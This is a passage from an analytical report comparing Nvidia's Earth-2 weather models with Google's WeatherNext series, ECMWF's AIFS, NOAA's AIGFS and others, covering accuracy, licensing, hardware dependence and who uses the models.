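A national weather service has to warn people about storms whatever its suppliers do, so it has good reason to worry about relying on one foreign company. Nvidia could lose interest in weather, raise its chip prices or come under orders from the US government.

In January, Nvidia wrote that organisations could run, fine-tune and deploy its models "on their own infrastructure", and a companion post presented the models as a way to build sovereign capabilities. Having the model is a real advantage over subscribing to a forecast. A subscriber loses its forecasts if the provider shuts down, but a service that has downloaded Atlas can keep running it on the chips it owns.

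The legal dependence on Nvidia is fairly weak. The main risk is that Nvidia changes the Atlas licence in response to new regulations. A service could avoid this by choosing a model under OpenMDW or Apache 2.0, but some Earth-2 models have neither licence.

The technical dependence is stronger, especially for HealDA. Moving a model to new chips also requires testing its forecasts. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, those differences can grow over a ten-day forecast. Engineers therefore have to run many past forecasts on the new chip and check that the average scores are as good, rather than just check that both chips produce the same map.

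A weather service that owns the weights also has to keep the model up to date. The European StormScope works with images from one generation of Meteosat satellites, and when EUMETSAT replaces them, someone will probably have to retrain the model. The computing may be affordable. Nvidia says it can train a CorrDiff model for the whole planet in under 3,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $9,000 at the rental price of $3 an hour assumed earlier. But the service would also need the training recipe and people who know how to use it, and a small country may have neither.

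Habit could matter as much as any of this. Once forecasters rely on Earth2Studio, the easiest computer to buy next is another one with Nvidia chips, because their software already works on them. An AMD system might be cheaper, but the manager who chose it would be blamed if a forecast were late.

Weather developers often write for Nvidia's CUDA first because they have Nvidia's chips, and much of this habit has little to do with Earth-2. EAGLE, a forecasting system from outside Nvidia, checks for the CUDA compiler during setup and uses it to choose a matching software library, according to EAGLE's *Runtime Environment*. The program that AMD's engineers had to patch for Pangu-Weather came from ECMWF. Nvidia's share of the chips that forecasters buy may therefore be high already, whichever models they run.

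## How does Earth-2 compare with Google's weather models?

When Nvidia announced Earth-2 in January 2026, it said that its Medium Range model outperformed Google's GenCast weather model. GenCast was more than a year old by then, and Google had already launched a better model, WeatherNext 2. But outsiders could download and run GenCast, but not WeatherNext 2, until Google made the newer model free to download in August. Four weeks later Google launched WeatherNext 3, and so far it has offered only that model's forecasts, not the model itself.

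### From GenCast to WeatherNext 3

Google's current series began in November 2023 with GraphCast, which makes a single forecast. GenCast followed in December 2024 and makes an ensemble of 50 forecasts in 12-hour steps. Google has since renamed them WeatherNext Graph and WeatherNext Gen. It published the method behind WeatherNext 2 in June 2025 and announced the finished model on 17 November in a blog post, *WeatherNext 2* (2025).

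In January, people could use WeatherNext 2 only through Google. They could look up finished forecasts in Earth Engine and BigQuery, Google's services for analysing maps and large datasets. They could also apply for early access to run the model on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI, according to Dataconomy's *Google's WeatherNext 2 pushes global forecasting to one hour resolution* (2025). A company that wanted to run a Google ensemble on its own computers had to settle for GenCast. The licences Google now lists for GenCast allow commercial use, though earlier terms may have been stricter. Nvidia allowed commercial use of Atlas, the model behind Medium Range, from the start.

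On 6 August Google released the code and weights of its newer models (Google DeepMind, *WeatherNext*, 2026). WeatherNext Cyclones is the version forecasters used during the 2025 hurricane season, and WeatherNext 2 is a slightly later update. A third model, WeatherNext 2-mini, has a grid of 111 kilometres instead of 28 and runs on a single TPU in a free online notebook. Google put the code under Apache 2.0 and everything else under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the material if they credit the source.

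Google launched WeatherNext 3 in Search, Maps and the Gemini app on 3 September. Businesses and researchers can get its forecasts through BigQuery, Earth Engine and Google's cloud storage, but Google asks them to fill in a request form first. Neither the launch announcement nor the technical paper offers the weights.

The license for Google's forecasts changes over time. A forecast for noon tomorrow is under Google's own experimental terms until 1 p.m. tomorrow, and under CC BY 4.0 after that. Researchers can then use it freely, but the time it predicts has already passed.

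On 13 November Google opened two of the datasets behind WeatherNext 3. Google DeepMind's *PARDIG & SatWeave* (2026) introduced them. SatWeave combines images from several geostationary satellites, which each stay above a fixed point on the equator, into one picture of the globe. PARDIG estimates rainfall. Radar in orbit measures rain precisely but only where the satellite passes, so Google trained a network to predict those measurements from satellite images and weather maps, and ran it for the whole planet.

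The accompanying paper, *PARDIG*, describes estimates at 15-minute intervals on a grid of about 10 kilometres, with a historical version going back to 1999. The estimates matched the readings of three radar networks and about 28,000 weather stations more closely than ERA5 did. Google provides both datasets as live feeds and as archives, according to Eastmoney's *谷歌开源Weather Next3气象模型所用数据集* (2026).

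### How WeatherNext 2 produces an ensemble

The members of an ensemble should differ for two reasons. The weather itself is partly unpredictable, and no model has learned its rules perfectly.

WeatherNext 2 handles the second problem with four networks, which Google trained separately on the same past weather. The networks came out slightly different, and where their forecasts differ, the training data probably didn't determine the answer. To represent the unpredictability of the weather, the program draws a short list of random numbers at each six-hour step and feeds it into the layers that rescale signals inside the network. The same numbers affect the whole globe, so a draw that speeds up a storm over the Atlantic can also change the winds and rain around it to match.

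Google trains these networks on CRPS, which rewards an ensemble for being close to the truth and suitably spread out. The training program makes two forecasts with different random numbers and scores them at each point on the map separately, so a network could in principle score well with maps on which neighbouring towns had unrelated weather. Each forecast uses the same random numbers across the whole map, which mostly prevents this.

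*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes faint hexagons in individual forecasts from Google's models. The hexagons follow the mesh of points that the network uses internally. Google's researchers first noticed them in WeatherNext 2, and they are still visible in WeatherNext 3, especially in its rain maps.

WeatherNext 2 is fast because each six-hour step takes a single pass through the network. GenCast, like Atlas, needs a series of small adjustments for every step. Google says WeatherNext 2 is eight times faster than GenCast and around 10% to 20% more accurate. A 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one TPU, so a single TPU could produce the usual ensemble of 64 forecasts in about an hour.

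Nvidia's researchers also tried training on CRPS, but preferred the slower method for Atlas. Google has evidently had better results with CRPS, but the two teams' networks differ in so many ways that it's hard to say why.

### Cyclones, where Google has the best evidence

Forecasters have usually needed one model for a cyclone's track and another for its strength. Winds across a whole ocean steer the storm, so a global model predicts its track best. Its strength depends on heat and moisture close to the centre, so predicting it normally requires a model with a fine grid over a small area.

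WeatherNext Cyclones predicts both on a global 28-kilometre grid. Google trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and on records of the position, top wind speed and size of nearly 5,000 storms. The network learns to predict these values directly, rather than deriving peak wind from a map too coarse to show it. That may be why such a coarse model predicts strength so well, but Google DeepMind says nobody fully understands the reason yet.

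In a paper in *Nature*, Google's researchers tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024. On average, it could predict track, strength and the extent of strong winds more than a day further ahead than other leading models, with similar accuracy. Three days ahead, it misplaced the storm by around 100 kilometres, less than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. Its error in wind speed was around 11 knots, or 20 kilometres an hour, smaller than that of HWRF, an American physics-based hurricane model.

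Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center worked on the paper with Google and use the model, so its live record is a useful check. Rasp and colleagues, citing the center's review of the 2025 season, report that the model set a new standard for live cyclone forecasts. It predicted that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica, and Google DeepMind says this let the center warn people in advance.

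Google now runs an ensemble of 1,000 forecasts for each cyclone, up from 50 last year. If a storm has a 1% chance of strengthening suddenly, even a perfect ensemble of 50 would miss that outcome about 60% of the time, while one of 1,000 would show it in about ten forecasts. Larger ensembles also need more chips, although one TPU could run 1,000 forecasts in less than 17 hours, at under a minute each.

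Atlas has a more limited track record. Its cyclone results come from retrospective forecasts of 46 storms from 2020. It produces only weather maps, so forecasters need separate software to locate and measure a storm.

### What WeatherNext 3 changed

A global forecast starts from an estimate of the state of the atmosphere that is already hours old. ECMWF makes a new estimate every six hours, but it waits up to three hours for late observations and then needs about three more to finish and publish the result. Its newest available estimate is therefore between six and 12 hours old.

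WeatherNext 3 supplements ECMWF's estimate of the atmosphere with satellite images that are about an hour old. At 14:00, for example, the latest ECMWF estimate describes the atmosphere at 06:00. The model takes ECMWF's forecast for 08:00, made from that estimate, and adds hourly satellite images from 08:00 to 13:00. It can repeat this every hour. Rasp and colleagues found that rain forecasts updated hourly were about as accurate as forecasts updated every six hours and made two to three hours less far ahead.

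Nvidia's HealDA replaces the conventional estimate altogether. This removes the dependence on ECMWF that Google's approach keeps, but the loss of accuracy is larger than Google's small gain.

WeatherNext 3 also has a finer grid, with forecasts of temperature and humidity near the ground every five kilometres, other surface conditions every 10 and the upper atmosphere every 25. The five-kilometre forecasts come from a part of the network that Google trained on data from weather stations. At airport stations not used in training, the model's CRPS for temperature was up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble at short range.

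Google presents the local detail as especially valuable for Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, but it may be least certain there. About 15,000 of the training stations belong to dense local networks, mostly in Europe and North America, and roughly 5,000 are at airports worldwide. The researchers found strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas, and corrected them by adding 2,000 artificial stations every hour, with values from ERA5 or ECMWF's forecasts. This helped a lot, but the model has still learned less from real measurements in those places, and fewer measurements are available to check its forecasts.

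Google also reports that early rain forecasts improved by up to 60%. That figure is measured against IMERG, a NASA satellite dataset that Google used to train WeatherNext 3. The improvement was up to 30% when measured against American radar and 10% against rain gauges. These smaller numbers are better guides to the model's accuracy, since Google didn't train it on either source.

For the upper atmosphere, WeatherNext 3 is about 5% better than its predecessor, which is equivalent to forecasting roughly six hours further ahead. Rasp and colleagues also compared live forecasts from several systems from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3 beat the latest version of ECMWF's AI ensemble by about 10% in the upper atmosphere during the first week of the forecast. Six weeks of one summer is a small sample, and the two systems' data went through different conversions, which affected the scores.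 After allowing for the conversions, they found that WeatherNext 3 still led on most surface measures.

### Is Atlas more accurate than Google's newer models?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of Earth-2 against Google's models. Nvidia's researchers left FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2, out of their comparisons. Google's researchers cite the Atlas paper but compare WeatherNext 3 only with WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's systems. Google says WeatherNext 3 ranks as the most accurate global model in independent live tests by Brightband, which tracks AI and physics-based forecasts, but it doesn't say whether those tests included Atlas.

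Nvidia and Google both measured their models against GenCast, which allows an indirect comparison. Atlas had a clear lead over GenCast only for about the first week. Google reports that WeatherNext 2 improves on GenCast by 10% to 20% across variables and forecast lengths. If both results held in the same test, WeatherNext 2 would probably be ahead in the second week, but either model could be ahead in the first.

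But the results may not carry over. The Atlas test covers 2020 and uses ERA5, while Google's tests of WeatherNext 3, which include WeatherNext 2 as a baseline, cover 2024 and use ECMWF's operational data. Comparing percentages across these tests is even less reliable. Atlas's early lead of nearly 50% over ECMWF's ensemble was for wind and was measured against the dataset Atlas started from, while WeatherNext 3's lead of up to 40% was for temperature and was measured against independent weather stations.

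WeatherNext 3 is probably more accurate than Atlas for most purposes, given its finer grid, fresher data and results against other current models. The evidence doesn't clearly show whether Atlas or WeatherNext 2 is more accurate.

Since August, anyone with a suitable computer has been able to compare Nvidia's Atlas with Google's model directly. They would run both models from the same ECMWF starting conditions, on dates outside both models' training data, with ensembles of the same size, and score the forecasts against weather station measurements. Atlas would still be at a disadvantage unless Nvidia first trained it further on ECMWF's operational data.

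The table compares the global models in other respects.

| | Atlas | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherNext 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | About 25 km | About 25 km | 5 to 25 km |
| Time step | 6 hours | 6 hours (hourly with a second model) | 1 hour near the ground |
| Starting data | ERA5 in tests; can use HealDA | ECMWF | ECMWF and recent satellite images |
| Ensemble | 56 members in tests | 64 members | 64 members |
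| Weights | Downloadable | Downloadable since August | Not offered |
| Licence | NVIDIA Open Model License | Apache 2.0 and CC BY 4.0 | Google's terms for live forecasts |
| Hardware in published runs | One Nvidia GPU | One TPU | Four TPUs per member |

Nvidia's downloadable models cover more of the forecasting process than Google's. HealDA prepares the starting conditions, StormScope predicts storms over the next few hours and CorrDiff adds local detail. MetNet, Google's model for short-range rain, covers the globe and, according to Google, forecasts 12 hours ahead in 15-minute steps. But it gives one forecast rather than an ensemble, and it isn't on Google's August list of downloadable models. The WeatherNext series has no separate counterpart to HealDA, since all three models in the table can work from ECMWF's estimates of the starting conditions.

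StormScope and CorrDiff also work on finer grids than WeatherNext 3, but only for the regions where Nvidia has trained them. A forecaster in Kenya can get hourly five-kilometre temperatures from Google, but would have to find local data and train a model to get similar detail from Earth-2.

### Why free models can pay for Google too

Google says it released WeatherNext 2 to help researchers, weather agencies and nonprofits. It hasn't given a commercial reason, but its business suggests several.

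Unlike Nvidia, Google uses the forecasts itself. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* presents the model as a source of local weather for people and companies through Search, Maps and Gemini. If better forecasts bring people back to those products, Google benefits without charging for the forecasts and can justify the research even if nobody rents a chip because of it.

Google also sells cloud computing. Its *WeatherNext, our most advanced AI for weather* describes ready-made forecasts and custom ones that customers can run on Google's computers. An electricity company might combine the forecasts with data from its own wind farms in BigQuery and pay Google for the storage and analysis. Google clearly has such customers in mind, since WeatherNext 3 predicts wind at 100 metres, about the height of a turbine, and the sunlight that reaches the ground.

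Google loses little by giving away WeatherNext 2 while keeping WeatherNext 3, a better model that it now recommends for all new projects. The two launches were only 28 days apart. This looks like a common way to sell software, in which a company offers an older version for free to attract users and keeps the newest for itself. Lerner and Tirole expected companies to release software in this situation, because they lose little income by doing so. Whether Google planned it that way is a guess.

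Demand for TPUs is a weaker explanation. The small version of WeatherNext 2 runs on a free TPU, which may introduce some researchers to the chip. But AMD's engineers have run GenCast on their own hardware, and Nvidia's Earth2Studio runs GraphCast, so Google's earlier models don't depend on TPUs. If the same is true of WeatherNext 2, a weather service that already owns Nvidia GPUs will probably run it on those. Google's free model could then help sell Nvidia's chips. Google also rents out Nvidia GPUs in its cloud, so it earns money when a customer runs Atlas there.

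Google's forecast service is a bigger threat to Nvidia than Google's free model is. If 100 weather services download WeatherNext 2, each needs a computer to run it, whereas they could all read WeatherNext 3's forecasts from a single run on Google's TPUs.

That run needs few chips. Each member takes about 6.3 minutes on four TPUs, so a full ensemble of 64 takes about 27 chip-hours. Google makes four full 15-day forecasts a day and 20 shorter ones that reach 48 hours. If computing time is proportional to forecast length, the daily total is about 180 chip-hours, which eight TPUs running around the clock could handle. Google would need more than that to finish each forecast on time, perhaps 27 for the longest ones, but that is still a small number for a global service.

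WeatherNext 3 uses much more computing than its predecessor. Each ensemble member takes at least 25 times as much chip time, although Google may have measured the two models on different generations of TPU. Training the two networks behind WeatherNext 3 took 13.7 chip-years, or about 120,000 chip-hours, compared with 3,450 GPU-hours for Nvidia's first FourCastNet. Better weather models can increase demand for chips, though in this case Google supplied its own.

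Depending on Google's forecast service has drawbacks for a weather agency. Google scheduled its GenCast forecast feed to be retired on 15 July 2026 and told users to move to WeatherNext 2 before then. Users who have since moved to WeatherNext 3 have had to change their programs again because Google renamed several variables. An agency that had downloaded GenCast could have kept running it. Google also describes WeatherNext 3 as experimental and tells users not to rely on it alone where lives or property are at risk.

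### What remained of Nvidia's lead after August

In January, Nvidia had an up-to-date global ensemble that anyone could download and use commercially, while Google kept its best model on its own servers. Nvidia's advantage largely disappeared on 6 August. Licensing now favours Google, because Apache 2.0 and CC BY 4.0 don't have a clause like the one that lets Nvidia change the terms for Atlas when regulations change.

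Nvidia still lets people download its newest global model, Atlas, while Google doesn't let them download WeatherNext 2. This helps a forecaster only if Atlas is at least as good as WeatherNext 2, which hasn't been tested. Nvidia's claim to outperform GenCast matters less now that people can use GenCast's successor instead.

Google's August release did not replace other parts of Earth-2, such as HealDA, StormScope and CorrDiff. A weather service could use all three with a global model from another developer. Nvidia could also add WeatherNext 2 to Earth2Studio, as it did with GraphCast.

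Google's new datasets might fill a gap in Earth-2. The European StormScope doesn't predict rain, because it lacks the second network that produces radar images in the American version. A European or African weather service could try to train a similar network on PARDIG's rainfall estimates. A 10-kilometre grid would blur individual thunderstorms, but the network would give the service a rain forecast where it has no radar.

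## What do weather agencies and other companies offer?

Weather agencies also give AI models away. The main public ones come from ECMWF and the US agency NOAA, which both had decades of forecasting experience before AI. Their models can take users from Earth-2, but an agency that trains and runs its own model on GPUs may still be an Nvidia customer.

### ECMWF's AIFS

ECMWF's AI model is called the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). AIFS Single makes one forecast, and AIFS ENS makes an ensemble of 51. ECMWF upgraded both to version 2 on 12 May (ECMWF, 2026). They forecast up to 15 days ahead on a grid of about 31 kilometres, and ECMWF runs the ensemble four times a day.

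The download page, ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* (2026), lists the model's weights under CC BY 4.0, the same licence as WeatherNext 2's weights. ECMWF also publishes the finished forecasts for free, so many users don't need to run the model.

ECMWF trained AIFS ENS v2 on 32 of Nvidia's GH200 chips in about a week. That is roughly 5,400 GPU-hours, or $16,000 at the rental price of $3 an hour assumed earlier. AIFS Single can run on one GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, according to *Anemoi*, an ECMWF presentation on the software behind the models. The software also runs on ordinary processors.

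AIFS is more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based model on some measures. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that AIFS's wave height errors are about 10% smaller and that its snow cover is generally closer to observations. But Google's WeatherNext 3 was more accurate than AIFS in the upper atmosphere in Google's own tests.

On 4 December ECMWF announced an experimental version of AIFS that forecasts up to six weeks ahead. It uses one-day steps instead of six-hour steps, so errors have fewer steps in which to build up. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports that the model matches the physics-based ensemble from the second week to the sixth, with much smaller systematic errors. ECMWF has released this version's weights too. Nvidia's DLESyM covers a similar range, but Nvidia offers it only for research and development.

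### How better data made some AI models worse

From 2023, ECMWF also ran AI models from other developers. By early 2026 it was running four: Nvidia's FourCastNet, Google's GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. It ran each one twice a day and put some of the results online. It stopped in May, when it upgraded its physics-based system.

*Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) describes a two-month test before the upgrade. The new system improved the physics-based forecasts, but none of the AI models benefited from its initial conditions. FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather did about as well as before, while GraphCast, Aurora and ECMWF's own AIFS got worse. Clare and colleagues found that errors in AIFS's forecasts of temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%.

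The models that got worse had all gone through fine-tuning, a second round of training on ECMWF's more recent data. Fine-tuning normally improves forecasts, but it also teaches a model the quirks of that data. For example, if the old initial conditions were always half a degree too warm over sea ice, a fine-tuned model could learn to correct for that. Its forecasts would then be too cold once ECMWF fixed the error.

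ECMWF fixed AIFS by training it on prototype data from the new system. That data covered only mid-May to September 2024 and one December, so it included little winter weather, which probably explains a small remaining loss of accuracy in the Arctic. Outside developers couldn't have made the same fix in advance because ECMWF doesn't offer the prototype data to users.

If Nvidia fine-tunes Atlas on ECMWF's operational data, as the model's developers suggested, it may have to repeat the fine-tuning after each major ECMWF upgrade.

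Ben Bouallègue and colleagues give other reasons for dropping the four models. The models were increasingly out of date, Aurora and Pangu-Weather had no rain forecasts, and several weather agencies now publish their own AI forecasts. Nvidia lost a good place to show its work, but it lost hardly any chip sales because running four models twice a day takes very little computing.

### Anemoi, the software behind AIFS

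ECMWF builds AIFS with Anemoi, which it develops together with national weather services across Europe. Anemoi prepares the data, trains the model and runs the forecasts, which is much the same job as Nvidia's PhysicsNeMo and Earth2Studio do combined. Its licence is Apache 2.0.

Data preparation may be the most useful part of Anemoi for a small agency. Anemoi's partners share a catalogue of more than 800 prepared datasets, totalling about a petabyte, and keep copies at seven supercomputing sites. They also share training recipes, so one agency can repeat another's work or adapt it to its own region. The same code can train a global model or a regional one with a grid of 2.5 kilometres.

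Germany's weather service, DWD, uses AICON, a model built with Anemoi, for its daily forecasts. Norway's Bris is close to daily use, and Britain's FastNet is still in research.

ECMWF's *Anemoi* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the presentation, names five European supercomputers that agencies can use for training: LUMI, Leonardo, Jupiter, MareNostrum 5 and MeluXina. Four have Nvidia GPUs, but LUMI has AMD's, so Anemoi doesn't tie an agency to Nvidia.

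### NOAA's models, built on Google's

NOAA took a cheaper approach than ECMWF by fine-tuning Google's GraphCast on a mixture of its own data and ECMWF's. The resulting model, AIGFS, is an AI counterpart to GFS, NOAA's physics-based global forecast. It runs four times a day and forecasts up to 16 days ahead. NOAA put it into service in December 2025, along with two ensembles.

AIGEFS, the AI ensemble, has 31 members. They vary in their initial conditions and in their model weights, which NOAA saved at several points during training. The other ensemble, HGEFS, combines those 31 members with the 31 members of GEFS, NOAA's physics-based ensemble.

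*The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that AIGFS is generally more accurate than GFS, and much better at predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones five to six days ahead. HGEFS beat both ensembles it combines on all main weather variables. This is a good argument for keeping the physics-based model, which probably makes different mistakes from the AI.

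Reports differ on how well the AI ensemble performs on its own. Wang and colleagues called it comparable to GEFS in October 2025. Two months later, insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reported that it extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours. TechSpot wrote "as much as 18 to 24 hours", so the larger figure may be the best case rather than the average.

NOAA's AI model, AIGFS, was weak at forecasting storm strength. A model trained on point-by-point errors tends to blur storms, because a sharp storm forecast in the wrong place is penalized twice, once where the storm was forecast and again where it occurred. NOAA changed how it scored the model during training, and now describes its forecasts of hurricane strength as comparable to those of GFS, the agency's conventional model. Wang and colleagues found that HGEFS, which combines AI and conventional forecasts,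 was still worse at forecasting hurricane strength than the conventional ensemble, GEFS.

One AIGFS forecast uses about 0.3% of the computing that a GFS forecast needs. Part of the saving comes from a coarser grid, with a spacing of 28 kilometres instead of 13. Doubling the grid spacing of a physics-based model cuts its computing to about an eighth, because the model has a quarter as many points and can take time steps twice as long. The ensembles are a fairer comparison because they use the same grid, and the AI ensemble needs about 9% of the computing of the physics-based one. Neither figure includes the computing used to train the AI models.

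Wang and colleagues don't state a licence for the weights or name the chips. Work by US government employees has no copyright in the United States, but NOAA built these models from Google's weights, so Google's terms may also apply.

NOAA may run AIGFS on ordinary processors rather than GPUs, judging by the model's speed. TechSpot reports that a forecast takes about 40 minutes, or nearly 40 seconds for each six-hour step, which is far slower than WeatherNext 2 on a TPU. However, the 40 minutes may include work besides running the model.

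NOAA's next computer won't clearly benefit Nvidia either. The agency's operational forecasts now run on twin Hewlett Packard Enterprise machines in Virginia and Arizona, under a contract worth up to $505 million over ten years, according to ExecutiveGov. In July, NOAA announced it would move this work to Google Cloud by December 2027. It will use Google's H4D machines, which have ordinary AMD processors, according to Google (2026). As of late October, NOAA was still working out how to make the move, according to *NOAA wants better forecasts* (Robles, 2026).

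NOAA's administrator, Neil Jacobs, said the cloud would give the agency access to the latest chips. Google's cloud has both Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, so NOAA could use either, but Google will probably have more influence over that choice than Nvidia will.

### Microsoft's Aurora and Huawei's Pangu-Weather

Microsoft released Aurora under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Microsoft could earn money when people run Aurora on computers rented through its Azure cloud. Nvidia could benefit too, because many of those computers contain its GPUs.

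Huawei is a closer match to Nvidia because it makes its own AI chips, called Ascend. It could in principle release a free weather model to help sell them, but its Pangu-Weather model is poor evidence of such a plan. Huawei trained the original version on 192 of Nvidia's V100 chips and released the weights for non-commercial use only. A company that wanted to sell as many chips as possible would have let businesses use the model.

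Huawei's share of the resulting chip sales would also vary greatly by country. Outside China, most people who download Pangu-Weather will probably run it on Nvidia GPUs, which Nvidia's Earth2Studio helps them do. In China, where US export controls restrict Nvidia's sales, a model tuned for Huawei's Ascend chips could bring the company much more business. The original release would make just as much sense as a way to show what Huawei's researchers and cloud service can do.

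### Start-ups that sell forecasts

Free models help weather start-ups, but their competitors can download the same models. Brightband, an American start-up, runs Atlas every day to make global forecasts and belongs to Inception, Nvidia's programme for start-ups. Its chief executive, Julian Green, said in Nvidia's January announcement that open models make comparison and improvement easier.

The Swiss company Jua sells forecasts to energy traders. Nvidia lists it as an Earth-2 user, but Jua also trains its own global models. A forecast that everyone can get for free is worth little to a trader, because market prices will already reflect it. This gives Jua some protection from free forecasts, as long as its own stay better.

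WindBorne Systems, another American start-up, flies its own weather balloons and sells both the measurements and forecasts. Of the three, it is probably the least threatened by Earth-2, because downloading a model doesn't provide new balloon measurements.

Companies that mainly sell ordinary global forecasts are in the most danger. ECMWF is a bigger threat to them than Earth-2, because customers can use ECMWF's free AIFS forecasts without running a model themselves.

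### Was Earth-2 the first fully open set?

In January, Nvidia called Earth-2 the world's "first fully open, accelerated" set of models and tools for AI weather. "Accelerated" presumably meant that the software runs on GPUs, as the software from several earlier projects also did. The table compares what Nvidia offered on 26 January 2026 with what people could already download.

| Developer | Models | Tools | What they cover |
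|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF and partners | AIFS Single and AIFS ENS | Anemoi, for preparing data, training and running models | Global forecasts and ensembles; software for regional models |
| University of Michigan | LaDCast | Training and evaluation code | Global ensembles on a coarse grid |
| Google | GraphCast and GenCast | Code for the models | Global forecasts and ensembles |
| Microsoft | Aurora | Code for the model | Global forecasts |
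| Huawei | Pangu-Weather | Code for running the model | Global forecasts |
| Nvidia | Atlas, StormScope, FourCastNet 3, CorrDiff and others | PhysicsNeMo and Earth2Studio | Global forecasts, storms over the next few hours and local detail |

The main challenge to Nvidia's claim to be first comes from ECMWF, which launched Anemoi in 2024 and described it as "a complete toolkit". Both AIFS models were on Hugging Face by August 2025 (ECMWF, 2025), and their licence allowed commercial use. If a "set" means a collection of open models with the software to train and run them, ECMWF had one before Nvidia did.

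Zhuang and Duraisamy (2025) also released a model, LaDCast, with the code to train and evaluate it, seven months before Nvidia's announcement. LaDCast is less useful to a weather service because its grid spacing is about 165 kilometres and its ensemble had a worse CRPS than ECMWF's. But it shows that two university researchers could meet a fairly strict definition of openness.

The strictest definition of an open model would require the weights, the training code and the data, all under a standard open licence. Earth-2 did not meet it in January. Atlas was under Nvidia's own licence, and its download page listed no training code. ECMWF came closer, although it has since fine-tuned AIFS v2 on data that outsiders can't get.

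Nvidia's claim is strongest if a "set" has to cover every stage, from raw observations to local storms. None of the other developers in the table had released AI models for all those stages. ECMWF only recently began running AI forecasts made directly from observations, according to its *From observations to forecasts* (2026). Its conventional data assimilation isn't part of Anemoi. By that definition, Nvidia was probably first, but in March rather than January, because HealDA, which handles raw observations, wasn't available until then. The claim also requires "fully open" to mean only that people can download the weights and use them commercially.

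Later in the same announcement, Nvidia left out "fully" and called Earth-2 the first "open" set that lets developers bring different weather models together. That claim is easier to defend, but Anemoi had already brought data preparation, training and forecasting together for about a dozen organisations.

### What agencies have and Nvidia doesn't

Public bodies run most of the satellites, weather stations, balloons and radars that Earth-2 depends on for measurements. Nvidia can replace the software that processes these measurements, but if governments stopped paying to collect them, HealDA and StormScope would have no input data.

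Nvidia also depends on ERA5, which ECMWF produces for the European Union's Copernicus programme using a 2016 version of its physics-based model. ECMWF has started on a successor, ERA6, which will cover more than 75 years. The first part, covering 2007 onwards, should appear in late 2027, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026). Nvidia and its rivals will all be able to train on ERA6, so it won't give any of them a lasting advantage.

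Weather agencies also have forecasters on call, which someone who downloads Atlas does not get. NOAA's forecasters work in 122 local offices and decide when to warn the public. They know which rivers flood first and which local officials to call, and they are accountable for mistakes. ECMWF promised 24-hour support when it made AIFS operational.

Nvidia doesn't need to take over this work to sell chips. Trying would be risky, because the agencies might then see their supplier as a competitor.

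### Chip sales without Earth-2

Nvidia can gain even if weather services choose another developer's model, such as AIFS, over its own Atlas. ECMWF trained AIFS on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia probably supplied many of the chips that run it. Zhuang and Duraisamy also trained LaDCast on Nvidia's chips, using the equivalent of one H100 for about 54 days.

Nvidia is well placed to supply the next round of public supercomputers. IT-Online reported in June that 35 supercomputers with Nvidia technology were in development across Europe, though the article reads like a company announcement. Weather is only one of their many uses.

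An agency with access to a suitable supercomputer could also train a model without Nvidia chips. In *AERIS*, Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (2025) trained one on 10,080 nodes of Aurora, an Argonne National Laboratory supercomputer with Intel GPUs. They also ran the training on LUMI, which has AMD GPUs. AERIS beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and was competitive with GenCast. But few weather agencies have a machine like Aurora.

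Chip sales from models such as AIFS also don't show that Earth-2 pays for itself, because ECMWF would have needed chips for AIFS even if Nvidia had never released a weather model. ERA5, a free dataset funded by European taxpayers, may have done more for Nvidia's sales to forecasters than any other free product.

ERA6 could bring in some more business, because many developers will want to retrain their models on it. But if a hundred of them each used as much computing as training AIFS ENS v2 took, they would spend only about $1.6 million in total at $3 per GPU-hour.

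## Who uses Earth-2, and how many chips does that sell?

In its January announcement, Nvidia named 14 organisations that were using or testing Earth-2 models. Only three were clearly using them in regular operations. The table shows what Nvidia reported about each.

| Organisation | Earth-2 model | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel Meteorological Service | CorrDiff | In operation |
| Brightband (forecasting start-up) | Medium Range | In operation, with daily global forecasts |
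| GCL (Chinese solar company) | Not named | In operation, to predict solar output |
| Southwest Power Pool (US grid operator), with Hitachi | Nowcasting and FourCastNet 3 | In use to improve wind forecasts |
| S&P Global Energy | CorrDiff | In use to assess local climate risks |
| Eni (Italian energy company) | FourCastNet and CorrDiff | Intensive testing |
| US National Weather Service | The new models | Evaluation |
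| The Weather Company | Nowcasting | Evaluation |
| TotalEnergies (French energy company) | Nowcasting | Evaluation |
| AXA (French insurer) | FourCastNet | Research |
| Taiwan's Central Weather Administration, JBA Risk Management, Jua and Metdesk | Not named | No details |

Some of the trials may have since become daily services, and others may have ended. Nvidia chose which users to list and didn't give the number of GPUs for any of them.

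The Israeli service gave the most detail. It runs CorrDiff up to eight times a day to make forecasts on a 2.5-kilometre grid. Its director, Amir Givati, said this takes 90% less computing time than running a physics-based model on a cluster of ordinary processors. He also said CorrDiff predicted six-hour rainfall in a recent storm better than any of the service's other models, though one storm is weak evidence.

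### Three projects and their hardware

Colorado State University's hail forecasts are the best-documented use of StormScope outside Nvidia. The team trained the model on radar data for Colorado and Wyoming and added measurements from its own radar. According to Nvidia's *Colorado State University Develops Real-Time Hailstorm Forecasting Model Using StormScope*, earlier methods were useful for 30 to 60 minutes ahead, while the new model forecasts severe hail skilfully two to three hours ahead.

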